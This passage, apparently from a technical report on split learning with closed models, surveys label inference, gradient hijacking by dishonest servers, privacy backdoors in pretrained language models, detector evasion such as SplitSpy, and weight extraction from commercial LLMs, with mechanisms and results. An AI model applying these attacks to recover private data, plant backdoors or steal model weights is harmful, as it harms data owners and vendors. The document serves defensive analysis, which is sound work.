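With more than two classes, p and y become lists with one entry per class, and the gradient at the last hidden layer is (p − y)W, where W is the output layer's weights. Early in training, a model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. Two examples of the same class then have nearly the same p − y, so the cosine of the angle between their p − y vectors is close to 1. For examples of different classes, it is about −0.11. Multiplying by W changes the angles, but examples of the same class still get nearly the same gradient.

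Liu and Lyu (2022) used this to group examples automatically in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*. Their attacker scales every gradient to the same length and runs k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. The attacker then uses one labelled example per class to match each cluster to its label. The same attack works on activations, without the scaling. The table gives the share of training labels the attack recovered from small image classifiers.

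| Images | Classes | Gradients, cut near the output | Gradients, cut after the first layer | Activations, cut near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| Clothing | 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 74.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 22.1% | 81.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Tissue samples | 2 | 100% | 96.4% | 99.7% |

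Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, needed no labelled examples. Their attacker knows only how common each class is. It creates a substitute for the label holder's layers, assigns every example a provisional label, and replays the training. It then adjusts both the substitute and the labels to meet three goals:

- The replayed gradients match the real ones.
- The classes have the right frequencies overall.
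- The substitute confidently predicts the provisional labels.

The last two goals rule out many wrong solutions that would also match the gradients. After ten epochs, ExPLoit grouped 99.96% of CIFAR-10 examples and 94.4% of CIFAR-100 examples correctly, although the attacker still had to work out which class each group represented. UnSplit, which matches gradients without the other goals, grouped 11% of CIFAR-10 examples correctly, about the same as guessing.

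ExPLoit recovered only 31% of CIFAR-100 labels after the first epoch. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that the label holder's layers change quickly at first, so a fixed substitute can't match them. SALT's tail is frozen, which should remove this difficulty for a client trying to infer the vendor's labels. Leaving more layers with the label holder reduced ExPLoit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 after ten epochs from 94% to 66%.

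Model completion, another attack from this period, uses activations instead of gradients. The attacker adds new output layers to its own part of the model and trains them on a few labelled examples, so the attack is only as accurate as the resulting classifier. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, it recovered 91% of labels for handwritten digits but only 15% for CIFAR-100.

Labels can also be quantities, such as prices, and Liu and colleagues' survey describes an extension of gradient matching to these labels. If the loss is squared error, a server that knows the client's tail can also solve for the label directly, as in the earlier one-weight example.

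These attacks mostly date from 2021 and 2022, and more recent work casts doubt on the ones that use activations. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that activation-based attacks succeed mainly because the usual test labels match visible differences between the inputs. A photograph of a cat looks different from one of a truck, so their activations form separate clusters whether or not the early layers have learned the labels. When the researchers relabeled the examples to break this match, the attacks did much worse or failed.

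They also claim to prove that deeper layers contain more information about the labels. That can't be true within one party's layers, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and can't add information about the label. Their measurements probably show that labels become easier to extract with depth, which is what a clustering attack needs.

Their defence is to give the label holder more layers. When the cut was moved three layers towards the input, the attacks did no better than guessing, and the model's accuracy improved. But in a two-part split, this makes the inputs easier to reconstruct. The criticism doesn't apply to gradient attacks, because p − y contains the label whether or not the label matches anything visible in the input.

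### Large language models leak labels twice

Zmushko and colleagues studied label inference in the remote-backbone arrangement. They used LoRA to fine-tune Microsoft's large language model DeBERTa-v2-XXL on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

The gradients the client sent formed two clusters, one for each label. The activations were mixed at first but gradually separated as the adapter learned to distinguish the labels. The server could use either to group the examples by label, so hiding only the gradients doesn't keep the labels private. A single labelled example would then show which group was positive.

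This fits the 2026 finding about depth. The cut is at the end of the model, and the adapters before it learn from the labels, so the activations become easy to sort by label.

### Adding noise to the gradient

Li and colleagues propose a defence called Marvell, in which the label holder adds random noise to the gradients before sending them. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't bias the gradients. Marvell sets the amount and direction of the noise for each class to make the positive and negative gradients as hard to tell apart as possible for a given total amount of noise.

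It measures the difference between the two sets of noisy gradients by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, added up in both directions. If this sum is at most ε, and ε is below 4, no attack on a single gradient can have an AUC above:

1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

An ε of 0.04, for example, limits every such attack to 0.595. To find the best noise, Marvell assumes that each class's gradients follow a normal distribution, so the limit is only approximate in practice.

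The best noise lies mostly along the line between the two class averages. Ordinary noise spreads equally in all directions, so most of it has no effect on the attack. In the skin-lesion test, each gradient had 1,600 numbers, so noise with 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient would typically measure only √(20/1600), or 11%, of that gradient's length along any one line. This is probably why the direction attack still scored above 0.9 against even stronger ordinary noise. Marvell reduced the score to about 0.6, and to about 0.5 at its strongest setting.

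Li and colleagues found that Marvell almost always leaked less than ordinary noise for the same loss of model quality. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, ordinary noise cut the ExPLoit attack's accuracy on handwritten digits by 77% while lowering the model's accuracy by 4%, but a similar reduction on CIFAR-10 lowered the model's accuracy by 38%.

Marvell's limit applies to an attacker who looks at one training step at a time. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine gradients from several epochs. There is good reason to think so, because an example's label never changes, so p − y always has the same sign. At the strongest setting, the noise is about twice the distance between the class averages. In a simplified calculation where all the noise lies along the line between those averages, with the same amount for both classes, the best attack on one gradient would have an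 AUC of about 0.64. Averaging over 20 epochs would raise it to about 0.94.

Liu and Lyu's attack also worked when the label holder trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. But the algorithm they used normally adds noise to the updates of the label holder's own weights, so the gradient at the cut may have stayed exact. If so, the test shows little about how well noise added at the cut would protect the labels.

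### Hiding the gradient without changing the training

Zmushko and colleagues add noise to the gradients without losing accuracy, because the client can remove it after the servers return their results. Backpropagation through fixed weights is linear, so the result for a sum of two gradients is the sum of their separate results. The client can therefore send g + z to one server and g − z to another, where g is the real gradient and z is a large random vector. Averaging the two results cancels z and gives the exact result for g.

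In a test on SST-2, a classifier trained on the messages sent to one server predicted new labels with at most 50.4% accuracy, and the model trained as usual. But the servers must not compare messages, because averaging them reveals the gradient g. A closed model normally has one vendor, who could see the messages to both servers.

*Split Happens* (2025) takes a related approach using function secret sharing, a cryptographic method. According to the paper, label inference fails because the attacker sees only masked gradients and holds only one of two parts of the shared model. To use this method with a closed model, the vendor would have to let someone else hold the other part.

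Zmushko and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one server and no noise. In the two-class example, the gradient is either −0.95 or 0.05 times (0.4, 0.2). The client sends the server (0.4, 0.2) whatever the label is, then multiplies the server's answer by −0.95 or 0.05 itself. To protect a whole batch, the client needs a separate answer for every example, because it can't apply different multipliers after the server has added the answers together.

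The client can lose this protection at the next step, when it sends the updated adapter back to the server, which can compare it with the previous version. With a batch of one and ordinary gradient descent, the change is the server's own answer multiplied by the step size and by either 0.95 or −0.05, so the server can tell which label the client used. For a larger batch, it could normally find the labels by solving linear equations. Zmushko and colleagues warn that a server might recover the gradient from consecutive adapters. They suggest running consecutive steps in separate trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the operator can't inspect. Adding noise to the adapter is easier, but they consider it riskier.

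The method could work better in a U-shaped split where the trunk is frozen and the client keeps its adapter. The server returns a separate gradient for each example, so the client could multiply each gradient by that example's p − y without extra traffic. The server would never see the adapter. This follows from the same mathematics, but Zmushko and colleagues didn't test it. It would be impractical for next-token training, because the client would need a separate vector for almost every token in the vocabulary.

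### Hiding labels in the activations

Protecting the gradients does not protect the activations, so Zmushko and colleagues add a second defence and call the combined system P³EFT. The client trains two sets of adapters and mixes their activations using secret random weights. It also regularly fits a simple classifier to each set of activations and adjusts the adapters to make that classifier fail.

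The table compares this with ordinary LoRA training and with training only the client's output layer, which sends no gradients to the server. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, then the leak. The leak is the best score that any of three attacks achieved at any point in training. Random guessing would score about 50, or 33 on MNLI, which has three classes. QNLI and MNLI test whether a model understands how two pieces of text relate.

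| Model and task | Output layer only | Ordinary LoRA | P³EFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 82.9 / 53.9 | 96.9 / 99.1 | 96.5 / 62.6 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 72.6 / 51.5 | 96.0 / 99.1 | 95.6 / 74.6 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 49.2 / 34.2 | 91.9 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 37.4 |
| Flan-T5, SST-2 | 92.8 / 55.8 | 96.1 / 98.3 | 96.1 / 74.1 |
| Flan-T5, QNLI | 83.2 / 58.7 | 95.3 / 98.9 | 94.7 / 63.0 |
| Flan-T5, MNLI | 73.9 / 34.6 | 90.5 / 85.9 | 90.1 / 40.0 |
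| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 94.6 / 59.1 | 97.4 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 68.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, QNLI | 77.0 / 53.3 | 95.0 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 62.9 |

P³EFT usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on MNLI by five. It is least attractive for Llama 2 on SST-2, where training only the output layer already reached 94.6%. P³EFT kept less than half of LoRA's improvement there and leaked more than training only the output layer did.

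The leak scores probably understate what a vendor could learn. The three attacks are k-means, the norm attack and a spectral attack, which ranks examples along the main direction in which their activations vary. Unlike model completion, none of them trains a classifier on labelled examples. The mixing and the client's output layer are both linear, so some linear function of the two sets of activations predicts the labels as well as the client's own model does. A single vendor computes both sets, so with enough labelled examples it could fit such a function without knowing the secret weights.

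A test with only one set of adapters supports this concern. The leak was only 62.9 on SST-2, but the client's linear layer predicted labels from the same kind of activations with 95.5% accuracy. Anyone with labeled examples to learn from could still read the labels easily.

### Training on altered labels

A client can also change the labels before it computes the loss. PSLF, a defence from 2023, flips them at random, so the server can't be sure that any particular label is correct. Zmushko and colleagues tested it with DeBERTa on SST-2 and found no setting that gave both high accuracy and a low leak. At one setting, the model reached 85.0% accuracy with a leak of 64.9. With slightly less flipping, accuracy rose to 92.3%, but the leak rose to 97.2. The two probably rose together because random errors average out over many examples, so the model learns the real classes and its activations separate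 by class.

*Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each real class with several fake ones. With two real classes and six fake ones, every positive example gets one of three fake labels at random, and every negative example gets one of the other three. The model trains on all six. To make a prediction, the label holder adds up the probabilities of each real class's three fake classes.

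This system, SecDT, targets the direction attack, which relies on there being only two groups. SecDT also scales all the gradients in a batch to the same length, which defeats the norm attack, and adds noise to the labels to hide the number of fake classes. On advertising records from Avazu, it lowered the average AUC of four attacks by about 0.45, out of the 0.5 that separates a perfect attack from guessing. Jiang and colleagues report that SecDT caused no significant loss of model quality and did better than Marvell.

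The four attacks were the norm, direction and spectral attacks and model completion. They didn't include ExPLoit or Liu and Lyu's clustering, both of which can handle many classes. Clustering might find the six fake classes, and the attacker would then only have to work out which ones belong to the same real class. That could be easy, because the fake labels within a real class are random and the model can't tell examples with different fake labels apart.

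Liu and colleagues' survey describes Improved PCAT, an attack that gets around label transformation, in which the client sends the server disguised labels. The server ignores the output layers trained on those labels and trains its own substitute. The attack copies the client's layers and reconstructs its inputs, so disguised labels don't protect the rest of the data. It doesn't test whether SecDT hides the labels themselves.

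SecDT also needs an output layer with extra outputs for the fake classes. A client with a remote backbone can add them to its own output layer, but a client using SALT can't, because the vendor's tail is frozen and has a fixed set of outputs.

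## What can a server do that breaks the protocol?

A dishonest server can return false gradients that train the client's layers to produce activations the server can easily decode. In experiments on images, this let a server recover private pictures without knowing anything about the client's layers. If the head is frozen, false gradients can change only the adapter, and the vendor gains little from that because it already knows the head. The vendor could instead tamper with the head before supplying it, and the client couldn't inspect it.

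### Hijacking the client's layers

*Unleashing the Tiger* introduced the main attack of this kind, called feature-space hijacking, in 2020. The client trains its own layers, f, and the server doesn't know their weights, their architecture or even the task. To carry out the attack, the server needs only public data of the same general kind as the private data, such as other people's faces if the private data are faces.

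The server abandons its part of the agreed model and trains three networks of its own. An encoder E turns public images into activations of the same size as the client's, and a decoder G turns them back into images. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of activations came from E rather than from the client. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The client sends its activations, f(x).
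2. The server trains E and G on public images to make G(E(x_pub)) as close as possible to x_pub.
3. It trains D to give high probabilities to E's activations and low ones to the client's.
4. It computes the loss log(1 − D(f(x))), which falls as D mistakes the client's activations for E's, and sends the client the gradient of this loss.
5. The client updates f as usual, which makes its activations look more like E's.

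After enough steps, the server applies its decoder G to the client's activations f(x) and gets an output close to x. The method isn't guaranteed to work, because D compares collections of activations and is never given a private image paired with its encoding. In principle, f could learn to encode one person's face the way E encodes another's.

In the original tests, this didn't prevent accurate reconstructions. The attack needed at most about 1,000 steps for handwritten digits and clothing, 2,000 for characters from many alphabets, and 3,000 for celebrity faces. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but barely affected the final images. The public data didn't have to match the client's closely. A server that trained on celebrity photographs could still reconstruct pictures of infants, even though there were none in its own data.

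A U-shaped split doesn't stop the attack. The server sends made-up inputs to the client's tail, ignores the gradient that comes back, and sends the discriminator's gradient to the head instead. It can also train an extra model to produce those inputs, so that the client sees its loss fall normally.

The server can use the same method to infer a single property of each example. It replaces the decoder with a simple classifier and trains both the classifier and the encoder on public images labelled with that property. The false gradients then push the client's layers to encode the property so that the classifier can detect it. In tests on faces, the server inferred gender with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than it needed to reconstruct the images.

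### Can the client notice?

*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) found that a client can't reliably detect a dishonest server by training a small classifier on its own activations to see whether they are still useful for the task. On handwritten digits, the classifier was 92.1% accurate after honest training and 91.5% accurate when the server had trained on random labels. A hijacked client's activations should be at least as informative, since the server must be able to reconstruct the images from them.

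SplitGuard instead has the client occasionally send examples with random labels. An honest server's gradients for these examples differ in length and direction from its other gradients, because learning random labels conflicts with learning the real ones. A hijacking server ignores the labels, so its gradients don't differ in this way.

In *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), the client briefly trains a copy of the whole network on 1% of its data. It keeps the gradients as examples of honest behaviour, then uses a standard outlier detector to check the server's gradients against them.

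Both methods detected the original attack in all 100 runs on each set of images. They differed in speed and in how often they flagged an honest server as malicious. The two SplitGuard rows show results under different rules for turning its scores into a decision.

| Method | False alarms, digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of first epoch before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast rule | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
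| SplitGuard, majority vote | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |
| SplitOut | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | about 1% |

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes SplitSpy, an attack that evades SplitGuard. The server also trains an honest model. Examples that this model predicts badly are likely to have false labels, so the server returns honest gradients for those and malicious gradients for the rest. Its SplitGuard scores were indistinguishable from an honest server's, and its reconstructions were about as good as the original attack's. The vendor of a closed model already has an honest model, so it wouldn't have to train one.

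Fu and colleagues' own detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, doesn't alter the training data, so the server has no test examples to look for. It measures whether gradients are more alike for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels, and how steadily these similarities change over time. It caught the original attack at step 59, the earliest step at which it could decide, and long before the reconstructions showed anything meaningful. It also caught SplitSpy and four attacks designed to evade it. In one of these, the server sent a mixture of gradients with 80% of the weight on honest ones, which still produced reasonably good reconstructions when there was no detector.

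Fu and colleagues also offer a proof, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. They argue that hijacked gradients are the same on average for every class, since the discriminator doesn't use labels. This doesn't follow, because pictures of cats and trucks produce different activations, so the discriminator's gradients can differ between classes even without labels.

SplitOut detected SplitSpy every time, and it detected at least 98% of attacks that gave the honest and hijacking losses equal weight. But its tests don't include SIA, a 2024 attack that trains the client's layers on both the real task and the hijacking objective. Liu and colleagues describe SIA as much less conspicuous. The detectors have also been tested only on attacks that begin at the start of training. Erdoğan and colleagues warn that SplitOut might flag honest gradients from later epochs as an attack, because it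 learns what is normal from the first epoch.

Adding noise to the gradients doesn't solve the problem either. In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (2022), Gawron and Stubbings had the client limit the size of the gradients and add noise before each update. The attack still succeeded, but it took longer, which could give a detector more time.

These detectors would be harder to use with a closed model. SplitGuard can't work if the server already has the labels, because the client has no chance to falsify them. Gradients Scrutinizer was built for tasks with a limited number of classes, but a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. SplitOut needs a copy of the server's layers or a plausible substitute. In one test, it caught every attack even though the client's substitute was a smaller network of the same type. But it used 75%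 of the client's data to keep false alarms at 6% or below, and a substitute for a commercial language model would be a much worse match.

### When only the adapter can change

No published experiment appears to test hijacking on a frozen head or on client layers taken from a pre-trained language model. Liu and colleagues' survey lists three hijacking attacks and marks none of them as tested on large language models. The argument below therefore relies on mathematics.

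Hijacking lets a server read activations from layers it doesn't know. The vendor of a frozen head already knows those layers, so it can train a decoder, or a classifier for a particular property, without sending false gradients. In SplitFrozen, the server can't send false gradients because it sends no gradients.

In SALT, the vendor can still steer the adapter by sending false gradients. The client sends z′ = z + S(z), which depends only on the head's output z, so no adapter can add information about the input that z lacks. But false gradients can stop the adapter from removing information that z contains, or change how z′ encodes it.

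The simplest case is a linear adapter, S(z) = Az. With a step size of η, the client's update is:

A ← A − η Σᵢ gᵢzᵢᵀ

Here zᵢ is the head's output for example i, and gᵢ is the gradient the server returns for it. The server can choose any gᵢ, so over many batches it can change how the adapter treats any pattern that occurs in the client's activations. SALT's real adapter has several layers, which makes this control less direct, but the server's gradients still determine every update.

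This matters most if the client adds noise after the adapter. In the earlier one-weight example, the head's output was 3, the step size was 0.1, and the correct gradient of −0.25 raised the adapter's weight from 0 to 0.075. A false gradient of −30 would raise it to 9. The client would then send 30 instead of 3.225, and noise with a typical size of 1 would hide far less of the value.

The client can limit this by capping gradients at a length of 1, which makes the same change take at least 30 steps. If it also scales down any message longer than a fixed maximum before adding noise, the server can't make the signal stronger than that maximum allows.

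A frozen tail also lets the client spot-check the gradients. The client resends an earlier message with a small change and checks whether the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts. In the example, changing 3 to 3.01 lowers the true loss by about 0.0025, as the true gradient predicts. The false gradient predicts a fall of 0.3, which is more than the whole loss of 0.125. With thousands of activations, the client can change them all at once in a random direction, so each check needs only one extra query.

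In ordinary split learning, the server's layers change at every step, which would make this check unreliable. The check also requires the server to return its predictions so that the client can compute the loss itself. A server that recognised the repeated message could forge a matching prediction, much as SplitSpy gives honest answers to SplitGuard's test examples. Nobody appears to have tried this check against a hijacking server.

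### A head the client cannot inspect

The vendor can also tamper with the head before training begins. Research on this risk mostly concerns models that people download and fine-tune themselves. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how to alter such a model so that fine-tuning writes private examples into its weights.

Their "data trap" is a unit that computes h = ReLU(w·x + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attacker sets w and b so that very few examples make h positive. When one does, the gradients for the unit's weights are:

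∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h)x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h

Gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of the private input x to w. An attacker who later sees the trained weights can recover x by dividing the change in w by the change in b. The attacker also designs the rest of the network so that this update usually shuts the unit off permanently, which keeps later examples from overwriting the stored one.

Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and language models they had altered, including some sentences recovered almost perfectly from BERT, an early language model from Google. The tampering lowered the models' accuracy, but Feng and Tramèr suggest an attacker could compensate by releasing a larger model.

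This attack assumes that the victim trains all the weights and that the attacker sees them afterwards. Neither is true in SALT, where the head never changes and the client keeps the adapter. Several related attacks have different requirements:

- *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) hides its trap near the model's input. The trap adds the same number to every feature, and the next normalisation layer removes it, so the rest of the model behaves as before. The victim can use LoRA elsewhere in the model, but has to train the trap's own layer fully.
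- The attack by Sami and colleagues tampers with the LoRA modules as well as the model, and the victim has to upload its LoRA gradients.
- Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, alter a model so that fine-tuning makes it easier to tell which examples were in the training data. The attacker only has to query the finished model.
- *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a model that has learned to repeat queries from its fine-tuning data when it receives a secret instruction. This also requires only queries.
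- PreCurious, which *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) summarises, prepares a model to overfit quickly, so that it memorises more of the private data.

A frozen head rules out the trap in *From Efficiency to Leakage*. The attack by Sami and colleagues remains possible if customers pool their adapter updates, so those customers should be wary of vendor-supplied adapters. *TriShield* (2026), a defence against this kind of tampering, assumes that clients can inspect the adapter they receive. A SALT client could even design its own adapter.

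Attacks that rely on queries are a threat if the client lets outsiders use the finished model. The vendor can't run that model on its own texts as long as the client keeps the adapter. It also has less need to, because it already receives activations for every training example.

Tampering is more useful to a vendor when it makes those activations reveal more. One of Feng and Tramèr's experiments, which uses frozen layers, comes close to this. They prepared an image model so that one feature took a large value for a single chosen image and zero for all others. Fine-tuning then changed the weights connected to that feature only if the image was in the training data, and they could tell whether it was by querying the finished model. The attack extracted nearly as much as differential privacy's guarantee allows, so they conclude that loose privacy settings are unsafe when the model's provider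 isn't trustworthy.

In split learning, the vendor could look for the large value in the activations before training finishes. Even with an honest head, the vendor could recognise a known document in clean activations, but a large enough value would also be detectable in noisy ones.

A vendor could also prepare a head that carries a copy of every input token to the cut, and build a tail that ignores the copy. Moving the cut deeper would then no longer make the text harder to recover. Feng and Tramèr's altered transformers use a similar layout, in which some features do the model's normal work while others carry the trap's signal to the last layer. Feng and Tramèr didn't test copying tokens this way, but it looks easier than their attack because the copy doesn't have to survive any training.

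A sealed head is a program, so it could do more than run layers. It might store one document and hide parts of it in the activations for another, or send data out directly. The client can block the head's network access and restart it before each input. But the client can't tell whether the activations contain a hidden copy of the current input, because it doesn't know what the layers alone would produce.

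Sami and colleagues call for ways to guarantee that a model is authentic. A digital signature would protect the client from someone who replaced the vendor's head, but a vendor can sign a head it has tampered with itself. To guard against that, the client would need an independent auditor who could read the weights, and proof that the program on its device uses those same weights.

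## Does the vendor's model stay confidential?

The vendor's model stays only partly confidential. A vendor that keeps most of a large model on its server can probably keep those weights secret, because the known methods for extracting weights do not scale to that size. The layers on the client's device are much more exposed, and in experiments a client copied the last few layers of a small classifier almost perfectly.

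The attacker here is the client. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) uses the term "functionality stealing" for the opposite case, in which the server copies the client's layers.

### What the client can collect

A client using SALT can collect three kinds of evidence:

- It can get the head's output for any input. The head runs on its own device, so these pairs cost nothing and the vendor never learns of them.
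- It can send the tail any activations it likes. The server expects 8,192 numbers per image and can't easily tell whether they came from the head and the adapter.
- It gets a gradient for each set of activations, and perhaps the prediction too.

Even a client that trains honestly receives a lot of evidence about the vendor's weights. SALT's run on CIFAR-10 took about 20 passes through 25,000 images, so the client received more than 500,000 gradients, or about four billion numbers, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights in total. Much of this information is redundant, but the client's main difficulty would be inferring the weights from the gradients, not collecting enough of them.

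In a U-shaped split, the client receives the trunk's full output and also chooses the gradient that goes into the trunk.

### Two gradients and one weight

In the one-weight example, the tail multiplies its input by a weight w, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient at the cut is:

g = w(wz′ − y) = w²z′ − wy

Suppose the server holds the label y and the client knows neither w nor y. The client sends z′ = 3 and gets back a gradient of −0.25. It then sends z′ = 5 for the same example and gets back 0.25.

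- The gradient rose by 0.5 while z′ rose by 2, so w² is 0.25.
- At z′ = 3, w²z′ is 0.75. Subtracting the gradient of −0.25 gives wy = 1.
- Either w = 0.5 and y = 2, or w = −0.5 and y = −2.

More gradients won't determine the sign of w, because both solutions give the same loss for every z′. Seeing one prediction would determine it, and so would choosing the label. At z′ = 3, a label of 0 gives a gradient of 0.75 and a label of 1 gives 0.25. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives w = 0.5, with the correct sign.

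This works because the gradient changes at a constant rate as z′ changes, but in a deep tail that rate varies with z′. Each gradient also depends on the product of the weights of all the tail's layers, and many different sets of weights give the same product.

### How far the mathematics goes

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that gradients can reveal a network with two layers. Their network has h hidden units and one output:

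f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

The gradient of f changes only when a unit switches on or off. If unit i switches, the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The attacker moves along a random line, finds each switch by binary search, and subtracts the gradient on one side of it from the gradient on the other. The attacker then uses the network's outputs to work out the signs. The number of queries grows roughly as h log h. Without gradients, the attacker needs about d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs. For an input the size of SALT's activations, d is 8,192.

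This network has no constant terms, so f(x) equals x · ∇f(x), and a client that has the gradient can compute the output even if predictions are blocked. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) are therefore not quite right about this network when they conclude, in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, that blocking predictions would leave the signs unknown. Split learning returns the gradient of the loss rather than ∇f, but if the loss is squared error, a client that chooses the labels can subtract one of these gradients from another to get ∇f, as in the example.

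The proof covers networks with two layers, and Milli and colleagues leave open whether it extends to three. For larger networks, they tested a practical method that trains a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without them. On CIFAR-10, copying the same type of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For the larger VGG-11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

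*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists reasons why exact extraction doesn't scale to commercial language models. Their inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. They use attention, normalisation and smoother activation functions, which existing methods can't handle. They are also far larger than any network extracted so far, and they return outputs with limited precision. Split learning removes the first obstacle, because the client sends continuous values instead of tokens and gets exact gradients back, but the other obstacles mostly remain.

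### Copying the last layers of a classifier

Li and colleagues tested model extraction in split learning on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacking client knew the weights of its own layers and the architecture of the server's layers, which were already trained. It received gradients but no predictions. The table gives the copy's accuracy for different numbers of server layers, with up to 100,000 gradient queries.

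| What the client used | 2 server layers | 5 server layers | 8 server layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, adjusted with gradients until the model classified it confidently | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| A generator trained with gradients to produce such inputs | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Similar public images, matching the gradients | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 training images and no gradients | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
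| 1,000 training images and gradients | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

With two server layers, every attack worked. With eight, the attacks that had no training images mostly failed.

The fourth row shows that the gradients weren't the main leak. A client with 1,000 training images copied five layers almost perfectly without using any gradients, by training new layers on top of the ones it already had. Training the whole network from scratch on the same images gave only 49.6%. The client's existing layers had already learned from the full training set how to separate these ten classes, so the new layers had little left to learn.

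A sealed head wouldn't stop this attack, because the client can train a new tail on the head's outputs without reading the head's weights. But the copy would probably be worse with a general-purpose head. The attack also did worse on harder tasks. With five server layers, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was more than 20 percentage points below the original's.

Gradient attacks work best against a frozen tail, because the gradients it returns stay consistent. With two server layers, gradient matching reached 92% accuracy when the layers were frozen, but only 53% when they were still being trained. A vendor that keeps its closed model frozen therefore loses a protection that ordinary split learning provides by accident.

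### Predictions hidden in the gradients

Li and colleagues recommend blocking predictions, because older attacks that use them succeeded even when the server held many layers. But a client that can choose the labels can calculate the predictions from the gradients.

Let gₖ be the gradient for one set of activations when the client supplies label k, and let pₖ be the probability the model gives that class. Each gₖ depends on its label only through p − y, as in label inference, so with the usual classification loss:

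Σₖ pₖgₖ = 0

The client requests one gradient for each label and finds the weights that make them cancel. In the earlier two-class example, the gradients were (−0.38, −0.19) for the positive label and (0.02, 0.01) for the negative one. They cancel with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so the model gives the positive class a probability of 5%.

With ten classes, ten gradients normally give one complete prediction, so 100,000 gradients give 10,000 predictions. One of Li and colleagues' attacks collected a gradient for every label but used the angles between them to estimate how likely each class was. The same gradients would have given the exact probabilities, so the last row of the table may understate what the client could achieve.

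This follows from the mathematics, but Li and colleagues did not test it. It doesn't work directly on a language model. The possible tokens far outnumber the values in the last hidden state, so many sets of weights would make the gradients cancel. It also fails if the server fixes the labels in advance.

### Copying behaviour or copying weights

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals for an attacker, neither of which requires identical weights. Accuracy means doing as well as the original on some set of tasks, and fidelity means giving the same answers as the original on every input.

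One attack recovers weights, but only from the last layer. A language model's final layer multiplies a hidden state of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but the scores can vary in only h independent directions. The attacker collects slightly more than h complete sets of scores, counts those directions to find h, and uses a standard matrix decomposition to recover W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

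Commercial interfaces didn't return complete scores, so Carlini and colleagues pieced them together from many queries that raised the scores of selected tokens.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

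Extracting the layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. OpenAI confirmed the sizes, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer. Later theoretical work includes *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), which studies much simpler models, such as hidden Markov models.

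Most vendors would be more concerned about copied behaviour than extracted weights. Even without split learning, a customer can train an open model on a closed model's answers, a process called distillation. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extracting weights poses any greater threat than distillation. Split learning makes distillation easier, because a gradient with thousands of numbers carries more information about the model than an answer does.

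### The parts on the client's device

The head is the easiest part to copy. If it contains only the embedding layer, the client can run it once for each token and record the whole table, which takes 32,000 runs for Llama 2. If it also contains a few blocks, the client can train a substitute on as many of the head's outputs as it likes. A limit on server queries doesn't affect either method.

The client may not even need the head's outputs, because the retrained head that Okada and Nishio compared with SALT learned only from the tail's gradients. That head works only with the vendor's tail, so the client still depends on the vendor.

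The client can also try to read the weights directly. Encryption protects the weights on disk, but the processor needs them decrypted to run the layers, and someone with full control of an ordinary computer can inspect its memory. Special-purpose chips make this harder.

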